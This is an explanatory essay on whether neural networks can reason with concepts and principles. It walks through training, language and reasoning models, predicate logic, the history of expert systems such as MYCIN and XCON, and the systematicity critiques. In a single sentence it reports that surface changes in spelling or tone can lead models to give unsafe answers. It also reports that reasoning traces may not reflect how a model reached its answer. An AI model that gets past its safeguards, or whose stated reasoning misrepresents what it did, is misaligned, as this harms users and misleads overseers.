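# Can deep learning reason with concepts, symbols and principles?

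## Concepts, symbols, principles and how a neural network learns

Deep learning is a way of building artificial intelligence by training a large network of simple computing units, arranged in many layers. Programmers run examples through the network, and an automatic procedure adjusts it until its errors on those examples become small, so they do not have to write down what the system should know. Chatbots, image generators and translation programs are all built this way. The method finds patterns in data, and researchers disagree about whether it can also produce the kind of thinking that people do in logic, mathematics and law, where they apply general principles to new cases.

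Gary Marcus, in *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, dates the disagreement back nearly seventy years, which makes it about as old as the field. He describes it as a choice between symbol manipulation, which treats thinking as a kind of algebra, and networks that supposedly resemble the brain. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton make the same distinction from the other side of the debate in *Deep Learning for AI*, their Turing Award lecture of 2021. They write that engineers in the logic-inspired tradition design both the symbolic expressions that hold the knowledge and the rules of inference that operate on them. In the brain-inspired tradition, engineers design only the rule for changing the connections, and the network has to learn the knowledge from data.

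### How training works

Each unit in a neural network multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The result goes to units in the next layer. According to *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025), this basic scheme has stayed the same since the beginning, but networks have grown enormously, and the largest have trillions of weights.

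Suppose a neural network must tell whether a picture shows a man. A black-and-white picture 64 pixels wide and 64 high enters the network as 4,096 numbers, one per pixel. The last layer outputs a single number, which should be close to 1 if the picture shows a man and close to 0 otherwise. The weights start out random, so the first outputs are useless. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes the three steps that training then repeats: compute the output and its error, work out how the error would change if each weight changed slightly, and move every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error.

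A network with one weight can show the arithmetic. Its output is w × x, where the input x is 2, the weight w starts at 0.2 and the correct answer is 1. The output is 0.4 and the squared error is (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36. By calculus, the slope of the error with respect to w is 2 × (0.4 − 1) × 2 = −2.4. The slope is negative, so raising w lowers the error. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is 0.2 + 0.1 × 2.4 = 0.44, the output rises to 0.88, and the squared error drops to 0.0144.

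Real training does this for all the weights at once, usually on a small random batch of examples at a time. The general procedure is called gradient descent, or steepest descent. Backpropagation made it practical for large networks, and *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (2026) presents backpropagation as the breakthrough idea in the subject. Backpropagation starts from the error and works backwards through the layers, finding the slope for every weight in one pass.

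Bengio, LeCun and Hinton attribute much of deep learning's success to depth. Features in one layer combine in many ways to form more abstract features in the next, and deep networks often do better on new examples than shallow ones with the same number of weights. In 2012 a deep network almost halved the error rate in a competition to recognize a thousand kinds of object in photographs, and computer vision researchers soon gave up their hand-engineered methods.

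### How a language model predicts the next token

A language model is a network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token. Tokens are words or fragments of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which one common program splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and converts to the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The network replaces each number with a vector, a long list of values that training adjusts along with the weights.

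Layers of "attention" then carry information between positions in the text. For each position, the network scores how well the other available positions match it, scales the scores to add up to 1, and uses them as weights to average the vectors at those positions. Keller and Eisenmann explain that the vector for "bat" may begin with features of both the animal and the sport, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier.

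A language model might be given the text "All men are mortal. Socrates is a man. Therefore, Socrates is", where the next token in the original is "mortal". The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. The error is about 0.69 if "mortal" got a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if it got 0.01. Gradient descent then adjusts the network to reduce the error, as it did with the pictures. Nobody has to label anything, because the text itself contains the answers, so developers can train on trillions of tokens. Griffiths and his co-authors cite estimates of 10 to 100 million words for a human learner. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) points out that the error falls in an almost law-like way as the model, the data and the computing power grow. To write a reply, the program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it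 to the text and runs the network again.

This training procedure contains nothing specific to men, death or rules of inference. A model that completes "Socrates is" with "mortal" may be applying a general rule, or it may be reproducing an argument that appeared thousands of times in its training data, since it is a standard example in logic teaching. The output is the same either way, so researchers have to alter the problems or look inside the network to find out which explanation is right.

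### What a reasoning model adds

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers train it further. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 found that improvements come increasingly from this later stage. In one common form of this training, people judge the model's answers, a second network learns to predict their judgments as a score, and the model learns to give answers that score well.

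A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) calls these steps a "reasoning trace" and describes the answer as a response that depends on both the prompt and the trace. The network computes each step from the text so far, including the earlier steps, so the model can build on intermediate results.

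*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) breaks the training into generating several attempts, evaluating them with an external signal, and making the successful ones more probable. If the model makes eight attempts at an arithmetic problem and two end in the right number, training raises the probability of the tokens in those two and lowers it for the other six. Nobody marks the individual steps. The checker may be a comparison with a known answer, a test that runs a piece of code, or a program that verifies proofs, so training can use hand-written rules even when the finished model contains none. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) notes that the method works only where answers are checkable, as in mathematics and competitive programming.

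In their lecture, Bengio and his co-authors described deep learning for tasks that need a deliberate sequence of steps as still in its infancy. Reasoning models are designed for such tasks, but their written steps should be treated with some caution as evidence of how they reach their answers. Experiments in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) indicate that rewarding correct answers does not ensure that the written steps played any part in producing them. A model can write out a flawless deduction and still have reached its answer in some other way.

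### Percepts, concepts and symbols

Each of the earlier pictures of men is a list of 4,096 numbers, so one can calculate how far apart any two pictures are. Pictures of men in similar poses will lie close together and form a cluster. A percept is such a cluster: a group of data points that resemble one another by some measure.

Suppose a better camera now takes pictures of the same men at 128 by 128 pixels, so that each picture is a list of 16,384 numbers. The old measure of distance does not apply to these pictures, and the old cluster contains none of them. A concept is a category that still picks out the same things when the form of the raw data changes. People use "man" this way, applying it to a sharper photograph, a pencil sketch or a police description. An engineer could shrink the new pictures to the old size and keep using the old cluster, but the knowledge that size is irrelevant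 would then come from the engineer. The writer Sarah Constantin, who distinguishes clusters from concepts in these terms, doubted that anyone knew how to build concepts into a learning system.

A symbol is a mark that stands for something, and that rules handle without regard to what it stands for. Bengio and his co-authors explain that in the logic-inspired tradition, a symbol has no internal structure and gets its meaning from its relations to other symbols. A neural network instead converts each word into a vector, and related words get similar vectors. If the vectors for Tuesday and Thursday are nearly alike, whatever the network has learned about one carries over to the other, which makes learning much easier. A rule over symbols doesn't depend on such similarity, so it would treat Tuesday exactly like a newly invented word.

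### Principles, and why Socrates needs a variable

A principle is a general statement from which we can deduce conclusions about particular cases. For example, from the principle "All men are mortal" and the premise "Socrates is a man", we can deduce "Socrates is mortal".

The argument about Socrates depends on parts that its sentences share. Replacing each sentence with a letter, as in "p, q, therefore r", loses those parts. Stanford's *Logic and Natural Language* shows that any three sentences fit this pattern, including "grass is green, Paris is in France, therefore the moon is made of cheese". Adding "and", "or" and "not" does not help, as David Chapman explains in Meaningness' *Probability theory does not extend logic*, because a logic that treats whole sentences as units cannot express that two of them are about Socrates.

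Predicate logic opens the sentences up. Write M(x) for "x is a man", L(x) for "x is mortal" and s for Socrates:

1. ∀x (M(x) → L(x)): for every x, if x is a man, then x is mortal.
2. M(s): Socrates is a man.
3. M(s) → L(s): line 1, with x set to Socrates.
4. L(s): Socrates is mortal, from lines 2 and 3.

Variable binding happens in line 3. It means temporarily assigning a particular item to a role in a rule. Here Socrates fills the place marked by the variable x, and Plato can fill it in the next deduction without any change to the rule. Both occurrences of x must have the same filler. Otherwise, the fact that Socrates is a man would prove that Plato is mortal.

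The sign ∀, "for all", is the quantifier, and it permits any filler, including a man who will be born tomorrow. Without it, one would need a separate statement for every man, and the conclusion would not cover any man left off the list. Records of a million deaths also give good reason to expect the next man to die, but this is induction, which leads to a high probability rather than the certainty that deduction gives anyone who accepts the premises.

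Whether a trained network contains anything like x is an empirical question. Yang et al., in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, report finding components that retrieve the value associated with an abstract variable. Researchers can also test a network's behavior for systematic generalization, which means applying a known rule correctly to new combinations of known parts. For example, someone who understands "dogs chase cats" also understands "cats chase dogs".

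In logic, the letter M means "man" only because somebody decided that it should, and nothing in the proof helps to decide which pictures show a man. Ordinary language also loses some meaning when it is translated into logic. In the Stanford page's example, "I went outside and opened my umbrella" describes an order of events, but the logical "and" doesn't record that order.

### The g factor

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look quite different. Psychologists summarize these positive correlations in a single statistical factor, g, which typically accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the differences in people's scores on a given test. A high-g task is one on which people's performance correlates strongly with g. Because g is defined by differences between people, only research on machines can settle whether high-g tasks are hard for machines.

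### Four questions in one

The question of whether neural networks can reason with rules combines at least four separate questions. For example, a model that fails because a word is misspelled is unreliable, but it might still be able to represent the rule, and a theorem about what networks can represent doesn't address that failure.

Keller and Eisenmann note that neural networks with enough units can approximate any continuous function, a result known as the universal approximation theorem. This covers a great many rules, at least over a limited range of inputs. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist but doesn't provide a method for finding them.

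Experiments give mixed results on whether training does find them. Griffiths and his co-authors review studies in which networks trained on perfectly systematic data still failed to generalize systematically. They also describe a remedy, meta-learning, which trains a network on many small learning problems so that it gets better at generalizing from each. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) reports symbolic structure in networks that had not been given symbols, which is evidence that such structure can arise through learning.

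A model may also have a rule and apply it badly. Changes in capitalization, spelling or tone can lead a language model to give an unsafe answer that it would otherwise withhold, and the International AI Safety Report found that general-purpose systems still failed at simple tasks such as counting objects. People also misapply rules. Griffiths and his colleagues mention that both humans and language models let their knowledge of the world interfere when they judge whether an argument is valid. How well a model seems to apply rules therefore depends largely on whether we compare it with a person or a calculator.

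The hardest question is whether a model can form new concepts, since everything discussed so far concerns rules that somebody already had. Mathematics is an obvious place to look. The essay *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* discusses a language model's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for almost ninety years. The result is remarkable, but a counterexample settles a question in terms that mathematicians have already defined. A proof that needed a new definition would be stronger evidence that a model can form new concepts.

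Most participants in the debate hold one of three positions. Some critics hold that pattern recognition does not produce concepts at any scale, and that AI needs a conceptual breakthrough to get them. Connectionists believe that thought arises from networks of simple units with learned connections. They see symbolic reasoning as a skill that both people and machines learn with effort, largely by practicing with external tools such as written equations. Advocates of neurosymbolic systems, such as Belle and Marcus in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (2026), do not expect neural networks alone to reason reliably, so they want to combine them with explicit symbolic machinery such as a logic engine.

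## Hand-written rule systems and the AI winters

The logic engines that neurosymbolic researchers want to join to neural networks come from the oldest tradition in AI. In the summer of 1956, mathematicians and computer scientists met at Dartmouth College for about eight weeks. John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence" in his proposal for the workshop, wanted to explore the idea that people could describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* traces both the connectionists and their rivals, the "symbolists", to that period. The symbolists wrote concepts and principles into their programs by hand and left only the deduction to the computer.

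### Newell and Simon's hypothesis

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two leading symbolists, believed that this approach could produce intelligence of every kind. Their central idea was the physical symbol system, which they defined, according to Rutgers' *Lecture 2 Quotes*, as a machine that contains structures built from symbols, along with processes that create, modify, reproduce and destroy those structures. An ordinary computer running a logic program is an example. They hypothesized that such a system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action."

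Serendip Studio's *Physical Symbol System Hypothesis* quotes Newell and Simon's explanation of "necessary" and "sufficient". "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence, including a person, will turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system. A neural network that reasoned well about everything without internal symbols would refute this claim. "Sufficient" means that any large enough symbol system can be organized to show general intelligence. This claim is much harder to refute, because a defender can always blame a failure on the system's being too small or badly organized.

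Besides symbols, a program needs a way to find the right sequence of steps among a great many wrong ones in limited time. Newell and Simon (1976) therefore argued that intelligence lies in "making wise choices of what to do next", so that the program finds good solutions early in the search.

### Machine translation and the first winter

In 1967 Marvin Minsky of MIT predicted that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. By then machine translation, one branch of the work, was already in trouble. The US government had paid for a decade of research on translating Russian scientific texts by computer, and in 1964 its agencies set up a committee to review the results.

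The ALPAC committee (1966) concluded that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that none was likely soon. In a test it cited, people read Russian physics papers in unedited machine translation 21 percent more slowly than in human translation, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower. After eight years of work, a project at Georgetown University still needed people to correct its output, and the corrected translations took longer and cost more than human ones.

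The committee printed samples from an article on space biology. One program had produced "cages of different fabrics" where the author meant cells of different tissues, and another had translated the Russian term for guinea pigs as "maritime piglets". The Russian words for cell and tissue also mean cage and fabric, and the correct sense can't be determined from rules of grammar. A human reader can tell from the subject of the article. Victor Yngve, who led the translation project at MIT, called this a "semantic barrier" and expected adequate translation only once machines could understand the text.

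Money also influenced the decision, since ALPAC found that the government had plenty of human translators. Hutchins (1996) argues in *ALPAC* that the committee's report ended substantial American funding for about twenty years, though several projects had lost their support before it appeared. Hutchins agrees that the translations were poor, but criticizes the committee for comparing them with the more readable results of a 1954 demonstration. The demonstration program only had to translate a small set of chosen sentences, while the systems of ten years later had to handle unprepared text.

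In Britain, the Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician from outside the field, for an independent view of AI. He spent two months on it, and the Council published his survey with comments by other scientists as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill blamed many of the field's disappointments on the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possible combinations as a problem gets larger. If ten rules apply at every step of a proof, there are ten billion possible sequences of ten steps, and a computer a hundred times faster can search only two steps deeper in the same time.

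Lighthill observed that programs escaped the combinatorial explosion only when their programmers had put in a large amount of human knowledge about the particular problem. He considered this a serious setback for anyone hoping to build general reasoning machines. McCarthy replied in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that researchers had known about the explosion from the beginning. He thought Lighthill had missed the real difficulty, which was finding any good way to represent knowledge of the world in a program.

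The report destroyed much of the British academic establishment's confidence in AI for almost a decade. American agencies were also cutting back, because the results fell far short of the promises. The 1970s became the first "AI winter", the field's name for a period when funding and interest collapse.

### How MYCIN made a diagnosis

Some researchers had already accepted that programs needed detailed knowledge of one subject. In the mid-1960s, a group at Stanford began building DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of organic molecules from laboratory measurements. Lighthill himself praised it. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* describes DENDRAL as the first AI program to emphasize specialized knowledge over general problem-solving methods.

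MYCIN, which the Stanford group developed in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for serious infections. It was an expert system, meaning a rule-based program for a single profession. Doctors' knowledge went into a store of if-then rules, and a separate part of the program, the inference engine, applied them. Van Melle, in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, puts the number of rules at about 500 and gives this example:

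*If the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and anaerobic, then there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is Bacteroides.*

Gram-negative bacteria do not hold a standard laboratory stain, and anaerobic ones grow without oxygen. The number is a certainty factor, which ranges from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). "The organism" is a variable, which MYCIN could bind to the first organism in a blood sample and then to the second. The rule therefore has the same form as "if x is a man, then x is mortal", with a degree of certainty attached.

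A simplified case uses this rule and two invented ones:

1. The goal is to identify an organism from a patient's blood. MYCIN retrieves every rule that concludes something about an organism's identity, including the Bacteroides rule.
2. The rule requires the organism to be gram-negative and rod-shaped. MYCIN prints a question about each, and the doctor confirms both.
3. The rule also requires the organism to be anaerobic, so this becomes a new goal. An invented rule concludes with certainty that an organism is anaerobic if it grew only in a bottle without air. MYCIN asks about the bottle, and the doctor confirms it.
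4. All three conditions hold, so MYCIN records Bacteroides with a certainty of 0.6.
5. A second invented rule gives evidence of 0.5 for Bacteroides if the infection entered through the gut. The doctor confirms that it did.
6. MYCIN combines the two factors: 0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8.

This procedure is called backward chaining because it starts from the question and works back to the facts. UT Austin's *Rule-Based Expert Systems* condenses it into a few lines of code. To prove a goal, the program first checks whether it is already in the database. If it isn't, the program looks for a rule whose conclusion is that goal and tries to prove each of the rule's conditions in the same way. If there is no such rule, it asks the user.

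The first rule's factor of 0.6 leaves a doubt of 0.4, and the second rule's 0.5 removes half of that, which brings the total to 0.8. Applying the rules in the other order gives the same result, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 is also 0.8. When the doctor is unsure of an answer, MYCIN takes the lowest certainty among a rule's conditions and multiplies it by the rule's own factor. If the doctor were only 0.5 certain of the rod shape, the first rule's 0.6 would fall to 0.3.

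*Uncertainty and Evidential Support* explains that most certainty factors combined the likelihood of a disease with the harm of missing it, so they were not quite probabilities. For example, the doctors gave extra weight to Pseudomonas in burned patients because it is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics.

MYCIN's rules gave good advice. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, by Yu, Fagan and colleagues, compared prescriptions from MYCIN, five Stanford specialists and several other people for ten difficult cases of meningitis. Eight outside experts rated the prescriptions without knowing that one set came from a computer. They judged 65 percent of MYCIN's acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5 percent for the specialists and 30 percent for a medical student. The evaluation covered only ten cases and started from written summaries that a person had prepared, but it is still good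 evidence that a few hundred explicit rules could match expert judgment in a narrow field.

MYCIN could not tell a rod-shaped bacterium from a spherical one, so a person had to look through a microscope and type in the shape, such as "rod", before the program could begin reasoning. Some of its questions depended even more on human concepts. One asked whether an earlier dose of a drug had been "adequate", and the rules that used the answer depended on the doctor at the keyboard meaning the same thing by the word as the doctor who had written the rule.

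### XCON and the expert system boom

The first major commercial success for rule-based systems was a program that checked computer orders. Digital Equipment Corporation let customers choose parts from a long list, so most orders were unique, and somebody had to make sure the parts would fit and work together. In *The Formative Years*, McDermott describes how he built a rule-based program to do this. He called it R1, but it became better known as XCON.

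A typical order contained about 90 components and took around 1,000 steps to configure, with an average of three possible paths at each step. A blind search would involve 3 to the power of 1,000 combinations, a number with 478 digits. XCON needed hardly any search, because its rules contained enough specific knowledge to determine the right action at every step. A rule might apply only if a certain type of circuit board was next in line and enough slots of the right kind were free.

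In late 1979 six experts checked XCON's work on 50 recent orders. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and most concerned finer details than human configurers usually worked out. Digital began using the program regularly in January 1980. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* later reported that XCON configured almost every Digital computer and saved the company $25 million a year.

Results like these brought funding back. In the early 1980s, investors put money into expert systems for law, medicine and other professions, expecting them to become commercially useful quickly.

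### The second winter, and Cyc

The market for expert systems crashed in the late 1980s. IEEE Spectrum attributes the crash to their reliance on specialized machines, which couldn't compete with the cheap desktop computers that were becoming common. This was the second AI winter, and by the 1990s neither symbolic AI nor neural networks were fashionable in universities. Cheap computers later helped neural network researchers, who could finally afford to run networks with many layers.

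Hardware explains when the crash came better than it explains why the approach failed to recover, since companies could have moved a profitable set of rules to cheaper machines. The history of Cyc also suggests that the approach had a deeper problem, because that project continued through the crash and for decades afterwards.

Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to give a computer common sense. Medical expert systems like MYCIN lacked everyday knowledge, such as the fact that a person can't be in two places at once. Lenat's team worked by hand, adding terms for facts and concepts and writing rules to connect them. By 2017 Cyc had 1.5 million terms and 24.5 million rules, nearly 50,000 times as many rules as MYCIN. IEEE Spectrum wrote in 2021 that Cyc was still nowhere near general intelligence.

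Cyc is strong evidence against the practical hope that enough hand-written rules would eventually produce general intelligence. It does not strictly refute Newell and Simon's claim, because they never specified how large a symbol system had to be.

### Getting the knowledge out of experts

The first problem was writing the rules. A program could use knowledge much faster than people could enter it, which researchers called the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. For MYCIN, according to Van Melle, a medical expert usually stated a piece of knowledge in English and a programmer translated it into code. Even formulating the knowledge was difficult, because doctors' decisions had more aspects than the simple rule format could easily represent.

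Experts also know more than they can list on request. McDermott's first version of XCON had about 250 rules, which he guessed was half of what it needed. He then showed its output to Digital's experts, who explained what was wrong, and each mistake reminded them of related cases they hadn't mentioned. Five months later the program had about 750 rules, so the special cases had taken about twice as many rules as the basic task.

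This problem is partly about money, since a better-funded project can hire more experts. But writing the rules never ends when the subject keeps changing, as medicine does. Most of the knowledge also seems to lie in the exceptions.

### Brittleness at the edge of the rules

Expert systems were brittle. They performed well on cases their authors had foreseen but could fail badly on cases just outside them. In *Major Lessons from This Work*, MYCIN's developers explain that their method suited problems in a "closed world", with a limited vocabulary that covers everything relevant. MYCIN chose its diagnoses from a list of 120 organisms, so it could not identify an infection missing from that list, even if all its deductions were correct.

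MYCIN's rules mostly recorded that one thing was evidence for another, without the reason, whereas a doctor could fall back on knowledge of how infections work. The developers give three examples: all E. coli are gram-negative rods (a definition), streptomycin can cause deafness (a cause), and E. coli had infected proportionally more left-handed than right-handed people at their hospital (a coincidence). All three had the same form as rules. If the program moved to another hospital, the definition would still hold and the coincidence probably wouldn't, but nothing in the rules distinguished them.

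MYCIN's developers planned to test it on hospital wards but never did, and they stopped work on its medical knowledge in 1978. The evaluations therefore didn't measure how well it performed across the full variety of patients.

### The frame problem

McCarthy and Patrick Hayes identified another difficulty in 1969. A robot's program might contain the facts that a red cup is on the table and that the lamp is on, along with the rule that after the robot moves an object to a place, the object is in that place. If the robot moves the cup to a shelf, the program can deduce that the cup is on the shelf. It can't deduce that the cup is still red or that the lamp is still on, because it has no premise about what an action leaves unchanged.

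This is the frame problem. A programmer can add a separate statement for each action and each fact that the action does not affect, but 100 actions and 1,000 kinds of fact would require up to 100,000 statements. A general rule that everything stays the same unless another rule implies a change would replace these statements, but the programmer would still have to write down the side effects of each action. For example, if the robot moves a tray, the cups on the tray move too.

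The shortcut also departs from ordinary deduction, in which a new premise can never cancel an old conclusion. A program using the shortcut might conclude that a cup is still on the table, then have to withdraw that conclusion on learning that the cup was on the tray. Logicians eventually developed systems that allow this, and they work in well-defined settings. In an open environment, a program still has to work out which of countless possible side effects matter.

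The successful expert systems largely avoided the problem. MYCIN interpreted a single snapshot of a patient's condition, so it did not have to reason about what its treatments would change. XCON did make changes, but only to a plan that nothing else was changing.

### Rules that interact

MYCIN's developers wanted each rule to be an independent piece of knowledge that they could add or remove without disturbing the others. Certainty factors made this hard to achieve. For example, MYCIN's format required the developers to split the rule "if A or B, then D", with a certainty factor of 0.5, into "if A, then D" and "if B, then D", each with the same factor. The two versions are logically equivalent, but if A and B are both certain, the single rule supports D at 0.5, while the two separate rules combine to give 0.75.

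The effect grows with the number of rules. Ten rules, each with a factor of only 0.3, raise the certainty of a conclusion to 0.97, even if they all reflect much the same evidence. *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* shows that combining factors this way assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether the conclusion is true. Symptoms of a single disease often violate this assumption, because one symptom may cause another.

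Under the original formula, a single contrary rule could also lower a diagnosis's score too much. Eight or nine rules might raise the score to 0.999, and one opposing rule with a strength of 0.8 would then cut it to 0.199. MYCIN disregarded anything below 0.2, so it would drop a diagnosis that had been almost certain. Under Van Melle's revised formula, the same evidence gave about 0.99.

*Uncertainty and Evidential Support* reports that MYCIN's rapid convergence towards certainty never became a serious problem in its own field. The risk is greater in larger systems. A set of 500 rules contains 124,750 pairs, and no author can check how the rules in every pair interact. More funding pays for more checking, but each new rule adds more pairs to check.

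### Two lessons from the failure

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a subject into their programs. This helps at first and is satisfying to do, but progress then levels off. Meanwhile, computing gets cheaper, and general methods that can use the extra computing power overtake the hand-built ones. Sutton named two such methods, search and learning.

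One of his examples was the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program a human understanding of the game. In speech recognition and computer vision, systems that learned from data replaced systems built on expert knowledge. Learning also succeeded at tasks that had defeated the early symbolists. Lighthill thought machine recognition of handwriting was completely out of reach, but neural networks were later reading checks for American banks. Web browsers now translate between dozens of languages with networks that learned from examples.

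The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that the successful systems still contain a lot of human design. For instance, engineers built image-recognition networks to treat an object as the same object wherever it appears in the picture. This weakens the strongest version of Sutton's claim, but it involves far less human design than writing 24.5 million rules by hand.

Sutton's lesson is an argument against relying on knowledge that people enter by hand, not against symbols as such. Search was central to Newell and Simon's theory, and a chess program manipulates explicit symbols for pieces and squares.

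Another possible lesson is that rules were the right approach, but machines had to learn them. MYCIN and XCON performed well where their rules applied, and the explicit variables in those rules let them handle new patients and orders. The bottleneck was writing and maintaining the rules. If a machine could learn general rules from data, it might keep the strengths of expert systems without needing a team of experts to list every exception. Learning would not automatically remove the frame problem, since a learned rule about moving cups could also leave out what happens to the lamp.

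In his reply to Lighthill, McCarthy wrote that most AI researchers thought they needed better ways to represent knowledge before machines could make much progress in acquiring it. A program that learns rules has to express them in some vocabulary, and somebody may have to choose that vocabulary. The Stanford group ran into this problem in the 1970s with Meta-DENDRAL, which used laboratory data to derive rules about how molecules break apart. The program found rules that chemists considered new and useful, but it stated them in terms of atoms and bonds, a vocabulary its programmers had given it.

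## The view that pattern recognition does not supply concepts

Meta-DENDRAL's programmers gave it the concepts of atom and bond, and it searched for rules in those terms. A neural network starts without such a vocabulary, so it must learn any concepts it reasons with during training. Critics have argued since the 1980s that recognizing patterns in data does not produce concepts. Their best-known arguments date from 1988, 2001 and 2017, when networks were far smaller than they are now. Some of the premises apply to every possible neural network, and others only to the networks of the time.

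### Thoughts made of parts

Two cognitive scientists, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, made the oldest of these arguments in 1988, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They observed that mental abilities come in groups. Any English speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. Somebody who learned English from a phrase book might not be so lucky. She could memorize "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" and have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Fodor and Pylyshyn called the absence of such gaps systematicity, and they argued from it in five steps:

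1. Thought is systematic too. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can think that the girl loves John.
2. This holds for everybody, so it can't be an accident, and a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. The explanation is that the two thoughts consist of the same parts (John, the girl and loving) in different arrangements.
4. In a neural network, whatever stands for a whole thought does not contain anything that stands for its parts. A network could therefore have one of the two thoughts without the other.
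5. The mind is therefore not a neural network at the level of thoughts, although the brain's neurons may form a network that runs a symbol system.

The same reasoning applies to inference. A network could infer that John went to the store from a sentence listing him among two or four people who went, but not from a sentence listing him among three. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that no human mind has gaps like this. They were also willing to bet that animals don't, so that any animal able to learn to choose a picture of a square larger than a triangle could also learn to choose one of a triangle larger than a square.

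Fodor and Pylyshyn admitted that an engineer could make a network behave systematically by following a policy of always giving it related thoughts together. They objected that nothing in a network's design enforces such a policy. Queloz (2025), in *Explainability Through Systematicity*, points out the mathematical result that a network can in principle implement a symbol processor. The dispute was about whether networks explain systematicity, and whether they must imitate a symbol system to achieve it.

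Step 4 was a claim about the networks that existed at the time. In the models that Fodor and Pylyshyn discussed, a unit labeled "P and Q" had no internal structure, and the label was only a note for human readers. Paul Smolensky, a connectionist, later proposed representations that do have parts. In an example from Marcus (2003), *Relations between Variables*, the list 110 stands for John and 011 stands for the role of agent, the person who acts. Multiplying each number in the first list by each number in the second gives a grid with the rows 011, 011 and 000, which represents John as the agent. To represent John as the person who is loved, the network multiplies the same 110 by the list for a different role, so it doesn't need a special unit for each combination.

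Only a weaker version of step 4 holds for all networks, namely that connecting simple units does not guarantee systematicity. Symbol systems don't quite guarantee it either. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), who side with the critics, concede in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* that one could write a symbolic grammar in which Ann can introduce Bill to Claire but Bill can't introduce anybody. But they argue that this grammar needs an extra restriction, so symbol systems, unlike networks, are systematic by default.

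Fodor and Pylyshyn challenged connectionists to name a mechanism that would produce only systematic minds. Training could be that mechanism if it reliably made networks systematic, and experiments can test whether it does.

### Why a network fails to copy odd numbers

Marcus tested one of the simplest rules, "copy the input", in the same chapter of his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*. He considers a learner that gets four examples: 1010 gives 1010, 0100 gives 0100, 1110 gives 1110, and 0000 gives 0000. People who see these expect 1111 to give 1111. When Marcus trained a small network only on numbers ending in 0, it generally answered 1110 when given 1111.

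Binary numbers that end in 0 are even, so 1111 (fifteen) was the first odd number the network received. The network's answer fits the examples as well as the human answer does, because every example output ended in 0.

A simplified network shows how the mistake arises. In this network, one weight connects each input digit to the output digit in the same position, and all four weights start at 0.1. For the input 0100, the second output is 0.1 and should be 1. The slope of the squared error is 2 × (0.1 − 1) × 1 = −1.8, where the last factor is the input. With a step size of 0.1, the weight rises to 0.28, and further examples bring it close to 1. The fourth input is 0 in every training example, so the slope for its weight is always 0 and the weight stays at 0.1. For the input 1111, the first three outputs are therefore close to 1 and the fourth is 0.1, which gives 1110 after rounding.

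Nothing that the network learned about the second digit carried over to the fourth. Marcus's own network had an extra layer shared by all the output digits, but this did not help, because backpropagation still adjusts the weights leading into each output digit using only that digit's error. Marcus found the same failure in another simulation, where the fourth input had been active during training. He first taught a network to invert all sixteen four-digit numbers, turning every 1 into a 0 and every 0 into a 1, and then taught it to copy the even ones. The first stage had given the network plenty of practice with a 1 in the last place, but it still could not copy 1111.

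People seem to extend such patterns to new material very early in life. Marcus and his colleagues played seven-month-old infants two minutes of syllables in a fixed pattern, such as "ga na ga" and "li ti li". When the infants then heard new syllables, they looked longer towards the speaker if the pattern changed ("wo fe fe") than if it stayed the same ("wo fe wo"). All the test syllables were new, so the infants could not have relied on remembering particular sounds. The experiment shows that they could generalize the pattern, but it doesn't show what mechanism they used.

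Marcus rejected the claim that networks cannot represent rules. If a single unit represents a whole number by its level of activity, a weight of 1.0 will copy every number correctly, including numbers the network has never encountered. His own claim applies to networks that spread a variable over several units and learn by backpropagation or a similar method. *Invariance, encodings, and generalization* (2021) concludes that whether a learning algorithm can recognize that two unfamiliar letters are the same depends on how the letters are encoded and how the algorithm is trained.

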